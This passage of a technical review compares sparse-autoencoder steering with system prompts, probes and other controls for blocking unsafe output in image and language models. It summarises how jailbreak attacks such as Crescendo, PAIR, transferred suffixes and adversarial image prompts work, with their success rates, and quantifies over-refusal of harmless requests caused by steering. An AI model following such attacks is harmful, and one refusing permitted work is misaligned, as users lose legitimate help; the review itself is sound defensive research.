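| ConceptACP | 69.1% / 30.5 | 89.2% / 43.4 | 95.4% / 82.3 |

On SDXL-Turbo, ConceptACP removes the target concept far more often than the other methods, with moderate damage to unrelated images. SAeUron removes it slightly more often than ConceptACP on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its FID of 266.78 suggests that it also ruins unrelated images. On SDXL, SAeUron does much less damage but removes the target only 42.1% of the time.

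The result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is hard to reconcile with SAeUron's original nudity test on the same model, in which Cywiński and Deja found that FID on everyday captions hardly changed. They computed FID against photographs, so their score isn't directly comparable with 266.78, but it would have risen sharply if SAeUron had ruined unrelated pictures. Steering too strongly in the retest would explain both the high removal rate and the damage. Another possible cause is that the autoencoder wasn't trained on parachutes, which aren't among the 20 objects in SAeUron's original training data.

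SAeUron's weak result on SDXL-Turbo may come from the choice of block. In one-step generation, it removed nudity in only 13.8% of pictures, compared with 7.4% without control. Xiahou and colleagues give an example where suppressing a single feature in the composition block removes nudity. Baker's far higher removal rate on this model also came from a well-chosen block.

### Rivals adapted by competitors

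*SafeDIG* and *ConceptACP* both had to adapt the other methods themselves, which seriously weakens their comparisons. *SafeRoPE* notes that designs made for U-Nets are difficult to transfer directly to diffusion transformers. Several results look like failures of the adaptation rather than the method. In one-step generation on SDXL-Turbo, ESD had an average FID of 0.61 and a removal rate slightly below that of the unprotected model, so the edit had changed almost nothing. SAFREE raised the share of unsafe pictures on Flux but lowered it on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

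The methods compared with SafeDIG also had less information about the new harm, sexual content. The researchers left it out of SAFREE's keyword list and out of the training data for EraseDiff and ESD, but gave SafeDIG's decoder some examples. SAeUron was at a further disadvantage because I2P includes hate and harassment, and Cywiński and Deja say that the method struggles with abstract concepts that lack distinctive visual traits.

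The retests show that SAeUron doesn't transfer easily to a new model without careful tuning. Because they leave open how well it would perform with that tuning, the size of SafeDIG's and ConceptACP's lead is uncertain.

### Running time

Xiahou and colleagues found that SAeUron raised the time to generate a four-step image on SDXL-Turbo from 0.68 to 1.19 seconds, an increase of 73.3%. At their assumed price of $4 per hour for a graphics card, this adds about $560 per million images. Cywiński and Deja reported an overhead of about 10% in their own setting, and 1.92% in the final version of their paper.

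The number of denoising steps may explain part of this gap, because any fixed start-up time makes up a larger share of the total when a picture takes four steps than when it takes 50 or 100. But SAeUron's autoencoder needs only a few matrix multiplications per step, so an extra 0.13 seconds per step also suggests an inefficient implementation. The 73.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much time a well-engineered version would add.

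### Adversarial prompts on SDXL-Turbo

The last comparison uses 931 sexual prompts from I2P, 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion, and prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk. The figures are the percentages of prompts that produced nudity in four-step generation.

| Control | Average | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 2.80% | 1.35% | 6.3% | 0.75% |
| ConceptACP | 8.63% | 5.97% | 16.6% | 3.33% |
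| SAeUron | 11.41% | 18.11% | 11.5% | 4.62% |
| UCE | 25.53% | 30.44% | 36.7% | 9.45% |
| ESD | 27.31% | 30.83% | 38.2% | 12.89% |
| None | 30.64% | 36.61% | 42.0% | 13.32% |

ConceptPrune has by far the lowest average, although it uses no sparse features. Xiahou and colleagues write that ConceptACP beats all the other methods on all three sets, but SAeUron does better on MMA-Diffusion. ConceptPrune also does some damage to unrelated pictures. In the nudity test with four steps, its FID was 45.8, compared with 39.1 for ConceptACP and 34.6 for SAeUron.

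Both sets of adversarial prompts are easier to block than direct requests. Without any control, ordinary nudity prompts produced nudity in 88.4% of SDXL-Turbo's pictures, more than twice the rate for either adversarial set. The rate for ordinary prompts was still 75.2% with SAeUron and 28.8% with ConceptPrune. Different detectors may explain part of the gap between ordinary and adversarial prompts, but the main reason is probably that the attacks were made for other models. Xiahou and colleagues took the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts from a search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reused them unchanged.

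Chavhan and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk directly against their pruned model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attack produced nudity in 64.8% of cases, compared with 76.1% for ESD and 93.2% for UCE. ConceptPrune's rate on reused prompts was far lower, at 1.35%, even allowing for the different base models. The direct attack is the more relevant test for downloadable weights, because anyone who has the weights can compute the gradients it needs.

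## A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini compared with a system prompt

Many of the image studies don't compare sparse features with a negative prompt. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, November 2024) makes the equivalent comparison in a language model, testing a single refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, against a system prompt. The feature made the model refuse harmful requests more often, but unlike the system prompt, it also made the model much worse at unrelated tasks. Later methods have reduced this damage by using more features or by steering only when a request looks harmful.

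### Two ways to make a model refuse

A system prompt's tokens influence every later token through attention. Using one requires no access to the model's internals, and a developer can rewrite it in a minute. But it has no strength setting, and the user's message can counteract it. The prompt in this study instructs the model to be responsible, to avoid harmful or misleading content, and to refuse if users repeat a request with growing insistence.

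To find the feature, O'Brien and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 6, with 24,576 features and k = 32. They had tried every sixth layer, and layer 6 gave by far the lowest training loss. The training text was about two billion tokens, mostly web pages, with some chats and jailbreak attempts.

They then asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. To find out which of these cause refusals, they fixed each one at 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless requests, including many role plays and hypothetical scenarios. Only about a quarter of the 52 features made the model refuse more of the harmful requests.

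Fixing a feature at a value c (clamping it) changes the activation to

x_new = x + (c − z) · d

Here z is the feature's current value and d is its direction, which has length 1. The researchers add the reconstruction error back, so nothing else changes. A clamp of 12 moves the activation by 12 if the feature is inactive, but by only 7 if the model is already refusing and the feature is at 5. The clamp therefore tends to move the activation further on harmless requests.

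Feature 22373 had the strongest effect in the trial, making the model refuse 97% of harmful requests and 65% of harmless ones. Feature 20528 was more selective, with refusal rates of 84% and 18%. The researchers chose 22373 for their main experiments and clamped it at 12 to maximize refusals or at 10 as a compromise.

### Which control wins

The table adds XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words (for example, "How can I kill a Python process?"). The multi-turn attack is Crescendo, in which another language model starts with innocent questions and works towards a forbidden request in up to ten turns. The last three rows give accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

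| Measure | No control | System prompt | 22373 at 10 | 22373 at 12 | 20528 at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, WildGuard | 58.33% | 69.50% | 90.65% | 96.02% | 79.10% |
| Harmful requests refused, XSTest | 90.50% | 96.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% | 94.00% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed | 55.92% | 29.36% | 42.74% | 32.58% | – |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard | 6.03% | 18.10% | 40.63% | 68.36% | 19.47% |
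| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.60% | 55.20% | 36.40% | 45.60% | 34.40% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 68.00% | 58.62% | 35.98% | 57.51% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 67.20% | 60.11% | 53.82% | 55.21% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 83.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% | 76.88% |

Steering refused more of the harmful WildGuard requests and fewer of the harmless XSTest requests than the system prompt did. The system prompt did better on the other six measures, but it more than doubled the refusals of harmless requests in XSTest, perhaps because a warning about harmful content makes the model react to words like "kill".

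A good control should widen the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Without any control, Phi-3 Mini refuses 52 percentage points more of the harmful WildGuard requests than of the harmless ones. The gap is 51 points with the system prompt, 50 with feature 22373 at 10, and only 28 with it at 12, so these controls mainly made the model more likely to refuse requests of both kinds. With feature 20528, the gap is 60 points. This feature made the model refuse more harmful WildGuard requests than the system prompt did, and almost the same share of harmless ones, with less over-refusal on XSTest. Steering would have looked better on refusals if the main experiments had used this feature, though its MMLU score is no higher than that of feature 22373 at 10.

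The multi-turn result is much less certain. On one of the five topics, a Molotov cocktail guide, 96.6% of attacks succeeded against the system prompt, compared with 45.5% for the feature at 12. This topic may favour steering, because the researchers found the feature in a refusal of the same request. On the other four topics, the average is 12.5% for the prompt and 29.4% for the feature. The prompt has an advantage too, since its warning about insistent users describes this kind of attack. In another run with the same system prompt, 71.2% of attacks succeeded, more than without any control in the main experiment. O'Brien and colleagues point to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. The two system prompt runs differ by 42 points, so the three-point difference between the prompt and the feature doesn't show which control is better.

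That second run served as the baseline for attention steering, which makes 64 of the model's attention heads give more weight to the system prompt. With steering, the model refused 91.6% of harmful WildGuard requests, but also 56.4% of harmless ones, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 56.3%. Attention steering can therefore do about as much damage as clamping a feature.

The researchers also tested steering, without the system prompt, against two automated attacks. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites its request after each answer from the steered model, so the attack is adaptive. PAIR's success rate fell from 91% to 41% at a clamp of 10 and to 10% at a clamp of 12, but at 12 the model also refuses most harmless WildGuard requests. The second attack was not adaptive, since it transferred nonsense suffixes optimised on the unsteered model. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 together at only 4 cut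 its success rate from 54% to 13% and lowered the MMLU score by three points.

### Why the model lost ability

At a clamp of 12, the model's MMLU accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the model was refusing to answer and found no refusals in any of the ability tests. It gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the others. Accuracy in world history fell from 81% to 27%. College mathematics fell the least, from 35% to 30%, but it started only 10 points above guessing.

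Reconstruction error doesn't explain the loss either. When the researchers passed the model's activations through the autoencoder without clamping any features, MMLU accuracy was 66.5%, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly to 85.7%.

Raising features other than the refusal feature can also reduce accuracy. Feature 216 steers answers towards philosophy, and raising it could hurt accuracy even more than raising the refusal feature. One answer included the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

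These checks make the feature's large, fixed value a likely cause, as with out-of-distribution activations in image models, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. They did try multiplying the feature's own value instead of fixing it, which should have no effect on a prompt where the feature is inactive. At a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy fell to 1.8% and the model refused 74% of XSTest's harmless requests, so the feature must be weakly active in a lot of ordinary text.

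Milder settings can avoid most of the loss. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping one feature at 1.5 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard requests from 59.8% to 72.8%, a gain similar to that from the system prompt in Phi-3 Mini. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.1% to 6.9%, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.4 points. But the usable range is narrow. GSM8K accuracy was 81% at a clamp of 1.5, 61% at 2.5 and 7% at 3.

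### A safety reminder on four other models

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that earlier attempts did poorly partly because they steered only a handful of features. Its method, CC-Delta, compares feature values on the words of a harmful request with and without jailbreak text around them. It picks the features that change most consistently and shifts them back towards their values in the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse. Effective settings often involve tens to hundreds of features.

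The researchers compared CC-Delta with a short safety reminder placed before the user's prompt. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers to twelve kinds of jailbreak, and IFEval measures how well the model follows ordinary instructions. The researchers used the safest CC-Delta setting that lowered no measure of ability by more than ten points.

| Model | Safety: no control | Reminder | CC-Delta | IFEval: no control | Reminder | CC-Delta |
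|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 72.8 |

CC-Delta is safer than the reminder on three models and less safe on one. The reminder barely lowers IFEval scores, while CC-Delta lowers them by 7 to 9 points. A better reminder might close some of the safety gap, since Assogba and colleagues picked its wording at random from a list, and two versions on that list also tell the model to ignore instructions. However, a developer can strengthen CC-Delta much further than a reminder. At its strongest, CC-Delta scores about 99 for safety on all four models, but fluency drops below 20 out of 100.

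### Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control

At the CVPR conference in 2026, Luo, Yang and colleagues, in *DACO*, presented Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control, a method for language models that accept pictures as well as text. Instead of working out what features mean after training, they start from concepts with known names. They take about 15,000 of these from the lexical database WordNet and find 50 captioned pictures that match each concept and 50 that don't. The concept's direction is

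d = mean(x over matching pictures) − mean(x over the others)

where x is the activation at the last token. These directions are the starting values for the columns of the autoencoder's decoder, and training then adjusts them.

After training, the method labels a feature undesirable if its direction lies close to the average direction of the concepts that another model rated most harmful. It labels features desirable in the same way, using the most harmless concepts. While the model writes the first 50 tokens of its answer, the method changes feature i in five middle layers by

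- −z(i) if the feature is undesirable, which removes it
- +0.7 if the feature is desirable
- 0 otherwise

Only the removal is selective, because it does nothing when no undesirable feature is active, while the addition increases desirable features by the same amount on every prompt.

Luo and colleagues compared the method with a safety prompt on three models. The two safety columns give the average score from an automated judge, which counts a safe answer as 100 and a controversial one as 50. MMMU is a set of exam questions about pictures.

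| Model | Control | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 65.2 | 54.3 | 54.6% |
| | Safety prompt | 71.1 | 62.2 | 51.6% |
| | DACO | 98.4 | 84.1 | 52.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | None | 66.9 | 20.3 | 34.6% |
| | Safety prompt | 89.1 | 31.0 | 32.8% |
| | DACO | 99.5 | 80.3 | 33.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | None | 71.9 | 64.9 | 66.3% |
| | Safety prompt | 89.7 | 75.5 | 62.9% |
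| | DACO | 98.7 | 97.0 | 62.0% |

DACO is safer than the prompt in all six comparisons and lowers accuracy on MMMU by about as much. It also over-refuses less. The Qwen model refused 9% of harmless requests with alarming elements without control, 11% with DACO and 22% with the safety prompt. DACO increases the time per token by about 15%. Sparse features performed far better here than in Phi-3 Mini.

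The lead over the safety prompt is probably real, but the table may exaggerate it. Luo and colleagues show how the labelling threshold and the strength of 0.7 affect JailBreakV and MMMU, which are both in the table, so the chosen settings may suit those tests unusually well. They also used fixed sets of harmful prompts instead of an attack aimed at DACO. The refusal rate also doesn't capture milder interference. When a user asked for a brochure about a family beach and the picture contained cigarettes, the steered model lectured about smoking before it wrote the brochure. Starting the autoencoder from named concepts seems to help only a little, raising the JailBreakV score from 82.2 with an ordinary start to 84.1.

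### Steering only when a request looks harmful

O'Brien and colleagues had already tried to protect harmless requests by running a separate safety classifier on each prompt and clamping feature 22373 at 12 only if the classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of harmful WildGuard requests and 9.1% of harmless ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. Both refusal rates are better than with the system prompt, and the MMLU score is less than two points lower. However, the developers of WildGuard also built the classifier, so the test suited it well.

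Other methods use the model's own activations to determine when to steer, without needing sparse features. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), CAST checks for a certain activation pattern before steering towards refusal, AdaSteer adjusts the strength to the prompt, and SafeSwitch uses a trained probe. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns an edit that leaves the activations of harmless prompts largely unchanged, so it doesn't need a yes-or-no decision.

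Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, use sparse features both to make the decision and to steer. Their gate averages the feature values over all tokens of the prompt, which gives a vector v, and computes

score = cos(v, w)

The vector w is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, restricted to the 256 features that differ most. If the score reaches a threshold, the model first writes a hidden draft of up to 32 tokens without steering. The method finds the 12 features that contribute most to this draft and sets them to zero throughout the real answer. It also raises two refusal features for the first eight tokens. In the researchers' tests, suppressing only the 12 harmful features led to few explicit refusals, and raising only the refusal features left many harmful answers.

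The main test used Qwen3.5-4B-Base and a new set of harmful requests with plausible cover stories, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. MT-Bench scores open-ended conversation out of 10.

| Measure | No control | Always steered | Steered when the gate opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Explicit refusals of harmful requests | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
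| Harmless counterparts refused | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

The gate opened on 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of others, which removed nearly all the side effects with almost no loss of safety. The gate's accuracy also makes the steering itself look hard to justify. With the detector's miss rate m at 0.7%, the formula for gated controls given earlier implies that the edit fails on about 26% of the prompts that the gate catches. If the developer instead returned a fixed refusal whenever the gate opened, at most 0.7% of the harmful requests would succeed. The gate opens on 4.3% of the harmless counterparts, so refusals of those would rise from 4.7% to at most 8%. Neither Ding and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues report this simple alternative.

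A gate may miss many more prompts outside such tests. Ding and colleagues set their gate using two thirds of their prompt collection and tested it on the remaining third, so the test prompts had similar disguises to those used to set it. The steering also worked less well on Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model, where harmful answers fell only from 82.0% to 51.7% even with steering always on.

Ding and colleagues name a much weaker baseline, with 65.0% harmful answers, after the Phi-3 study's method. Their adaptation suppresses features that are typical of harmful prompts instead of raising a refusal feature, so its result is weak evidence of how feature 22373 would compare. They also didn't test a system prompt, so it's unknown whether their gated method would beat one on the same model.

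## Sparse features compared with simpler directions in language models

Steering needs only a direction, which developers can find without training an autoencoder on billions of tokens. The tests against system prompts therefore don't show whether the sparse features contributed anything that a simpler direction would not. Researchers have compared sparse features with simpler methods most thoroughly in language models, where sparse features have seldom beaten the best of those methods.

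### Three cheaper directions

The simplest alternative is a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it. Luo and colleagues used this kind of direction as a starting point for their autoencoder. To steer, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations. In the toy example, the nude prompt (2.6, 0.8) minus the clothed person (2.0, 0) gives (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the nudity feature's direction because the two prompts differ only in nudity. If half of the examples without nudity were landscapes at (0.3, 0), the average for that set would be (1.15, 0) and the difference would be (1.45, 0.8). Subtracting that vector would also remove much of the person.

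The weights w of a linear probe, like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also give a direction. But training adjusts them only to separate the two sets of examples. If people's vectors vary a lot in the first coordinate, a toy probe would learn to ignore it and end up with w close to (0, 1). It would detect nudity well, but subtracting 0.8w from the nude prompt's vector gives (2.6, 0), which is not the clothed person's vector.

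The third kind of direction is already in the model, as the output vector of a neuron. Each layer of a language model contains neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds that number times its fixed output vector to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", since the context determines how much of the vector the neuron adds. A developer can add the same vector by hand, which requires finding the right neuron but no training or labels.

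### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such directions with prompts and fine-tuning. It tested two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from published descriptions of sparse features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and the unsteered model supplied 72 ordinary answers. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples.

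In the steering test, the model had to follow an everyday instruction while working in the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths, then scored it on five others. A language model wrote the competing prompt for each concept.

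The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the weights, and LoReFT trains an edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
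|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the models best. Its average score rose from 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, while the average for sparse features stayed at about 0.165. The difference of means beat the sparse feature on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, and most of its advantage came from the earlier layer in each model.

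Neither of these two methods steered well. The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the answers steered with sparse features scored zero. At least 76% of the answers steered with the difference of means also scored zero.

The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the sparse features. Using labelled examples to choose sparse features greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. Similarly, Cassano and colleagues found that features in image models that located an object well often damaged the picture when used to remove that object.

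Some aspects of the benchmark put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The descriptions of their features came from an automated process that, according to Wu and colleagues, tends to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. The autoencoders for the 2B model were trained on its version without chat training. The detection test was also easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on it, about the same as the best sparse features.

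AxBench also provides little evidence about safety, because its task is to add a harmless topic, such as a bridge. A prompt for such a topic faces no opposing instruction, whereas a safety prompt competes with a user who wants the forbidden answer. Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control, for instance, beat a safety prompt in all six of its safety comparisons.

### Choosing features by what they do

AxBench used labelled examples to select features by what activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) proposes selecting them by their effect instead. Its output score compares the tokens that a feature's direction should promote, according to the model's output layer, with the change in the model's predictions when a developer steers with the feature. The researchers dropped features with low scores, generated 50 short texts with each remaining one, and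 counted how often words related to the concept appeared. Average success rose in both Gemma 2 models, even in the later layers.

This filter raises the average partly by dropping concepts, which does not help a developer who needs one of the dropped concepts. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the output score and the success measure both depend on the words a feature promotes.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label sparse autoencoder features, which came close to LoRA on AxBench. LoRA scored 0.615 in the original AxBench test, almost four times as much as the sparse features but about 30% less than the prompt. Good selection can therefore close most of the gap with fine-tuning, though not with prompting. However, the procedure uses labels, and avoiding labels was a main attraction of sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen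 and Hansen also found that very sparse features may not be necessary for steering, which makes it less clear what sparsity contributes.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that activation is a poor guide to which features to use for steering. The usual practice of choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. This is partly because an autoencoder can split one concept among several features. Features whose directions resemble that of a linear probe often steer about equally well, even if the ranking by activity omits them.

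Readable descriptions aren't enough to choose which feature to steer, either. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, Anthropic researchers describe ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature steers the answer to a given prompt. For example, three features all seem to be about blue, but only one steers the answer when the model is asked what colour a sapphire is. The researchers picked the groups for this property, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

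Steering with a feature may also require an impractically high strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded features that barely changed the output, then tested the rest at strengths of up to 20. At layer 20 of a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the features needed a strength above 20, compared with 46% at layer 36.

### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had early success with steering. Nanda (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, described a single sparse feature for anger in GPT-2 XL that improved on an existing steering vector for anger without performing worse in other respects. The team then looked for a practical task that would show autoencoders were useful, and chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts.

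Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on sparse features and on ordinary activations, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data. They expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable features to generalise better, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. Instead, the linear probes trained on ordinary activations did better and were nearly perfect. The team concluded that such probes need little compute and work very well, and gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

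The baseline was almost perfect, so this task alone could not have shown a large advantage for sparse features. Other tests left more room for improvement, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that probes on sparse features don't consistently beat simpler ones in difficult conditions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also used sparse features to find misleading correlations and badly labelled data. The features looked promising at first, but simple methods without an autoencoder then achieved similar results.

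In a smaller experiment, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared sparse features with the raw coordinates from which the autoencoder had learned them, using the same selection procedure for both. For each class, it picked the best single feature and the best single coordinate on 600 labelled texts, then tested them on 1,200 others. The selected features were no better as detectors than the selected coordinates.

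These results matter for safety controls that use features only as a gate. Ding and colleagues' gate, for example, worked well on harmful prompts, but a linear probe on the same activations is an obvious alternative.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely into readable parts, towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate recent misbehaviour and the growing share of reasoning that models don't write down. This change raises the standard for sparse autoencoders, which now have to help with practical tasks, but it isn't a judgement on the method itself.

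### Neurons that need no training

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In November 2026, two groups argued that this view was too pessimistic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

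In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

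In Part 2 of their Anthropic fellowship study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for safety tasks in open models. They chose the neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

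The detection result fits the DeepMind findings, since labelled examples help when the harm is known in advance. The steering result is less favourable to sparse autoencoders. If an output vector already in the model steers as well as a trained direction, training needs another justification. However, the method for selecting neurons considered their effects, while AxBench's method for selecting sparse features did not, so the two studies don't establish that neurons are better for steering than well-chosen sparse features.

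Some sparse features closely match individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained two autoencoders on the neurons' combined output at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Each had 262,144 features, and they differed only in their random starting values. About 4.4% of the features closely matched a single neuron, and these accounted for 19.2% of all feature activity. Of the features that matched a neuron, 83.4% reappeared in the second autoencoder, compared with 1.2% of the others.

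A developer who retrains an autoencoder can therefore expect to lose most of its features. Only close matches counted as the same feature, so a concept may survive in a slightly different form or spread over several features. The developer would still have to find it again and retune any safety setting tied to the old feature number.

### One vector with four effects

All these comparisons assume that a direction has one meaning, which grows stronger as the developer scales it up. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. Chris Olah of Anthropic stated the hypothesis as two rules: a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector, and a combination of concepts corresponds to the sum of their vectors.

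Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, produced counterexamples to both rules in ordinary language models. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and found four strengths at which it steers for four different tasks:

x + α₁v → task 1, x + α₂v → task 2, x + α₃v → task 3, x + α₄v → task 4

At each strength, the vector steers for that task alone. One task is writing with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, v₁ steers for one task and v₂ for another, but v₁ + v₂ steers for a third, unrelated task.

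Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, which helps explain the first result. Because of this rescaling, a longer steering vector also shrinks everything else in the stream. For example, if the activation is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 1), rescaling their sum to length 1 gives about (0.71, 0.71), which reduces the original component from 1 to 0.71.

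| Strength | Sum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| 10 | (1, 10) | (0.10, 1.00) |

Increasing the strength moves the activation along an arc, and later layers can respond differently at each point. At a strength of 10, only a tenth of the original content remains. The same loss may contribute to the wrong answers Phi-3 Mini gave when its refusal feature was set very high.

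A feature's effect is therefore predictable from its strength only over some range. For small changes, the effect of almost any direction is roughly proportional to its strength. For larger changes, a test at one strength is weak evidence about another, so a developer who finds strengths of 2 and 6 harmless still has to test 4. The second experiment raises the same concern about combinations. A developer who suppresses nudity with one vector and violence with another has to test both together, even if each works well alone.

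One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, whereas sparse features come from reconstructing ordinary activations and nobody optimised them for four separate effects. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that a typical sparse feature is one. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call sparse features or differences of means more natural than trained vectors, which usually steer better, and invites critics to define "natural" precisely. Hewitt also grants that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts.

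How much linearity matters depends on the use. A developer can test a steering vector directly, without a theory of what it means. But linearity is essential to the larger project of reading a model's concepts from its activations. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah accepts that a concept might need several dimensions, but writes that if representations are not mathematically linear, "it's back to the drawing board".

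### Finding concepts without labels

The difference of means and the linear probe both require the developer to name the concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder provides many candidate features before the developer knows what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues found their candidates in a single refusal, although they needed labelled prompts to choose among them. Principal component analysis, which takes the direction of greatest variation, also needs no contrasting examples, but it did worse than sparse features on AxBench, scoring 0.652 for detection and 0.105 for steering.

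Wu and colleagues point out that a supervised collection of directions is easy to extend, because a developer can add a concept without retraining the rest. They built such collections for 16,000 concepts. But someone has to list the concepts, and an unexpected behaviour may depend on one that isn't listed. Neurons, like sparse features, don't require such a list. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, a task in which the auditor is deliberately not told the relevant concept.

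Sparse autoencoders can also remove noise from a direction computed from labelled examples. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) rebuild each activation from only the features that differ most between the two sets of examples. They then compute the difference of means or train the probe on the rebuilt activations. In the toy example with landscapes in the second set, this filter could drop "beach" but would keep "person", which also differs between the sets, so matching the examples carefully would help more.

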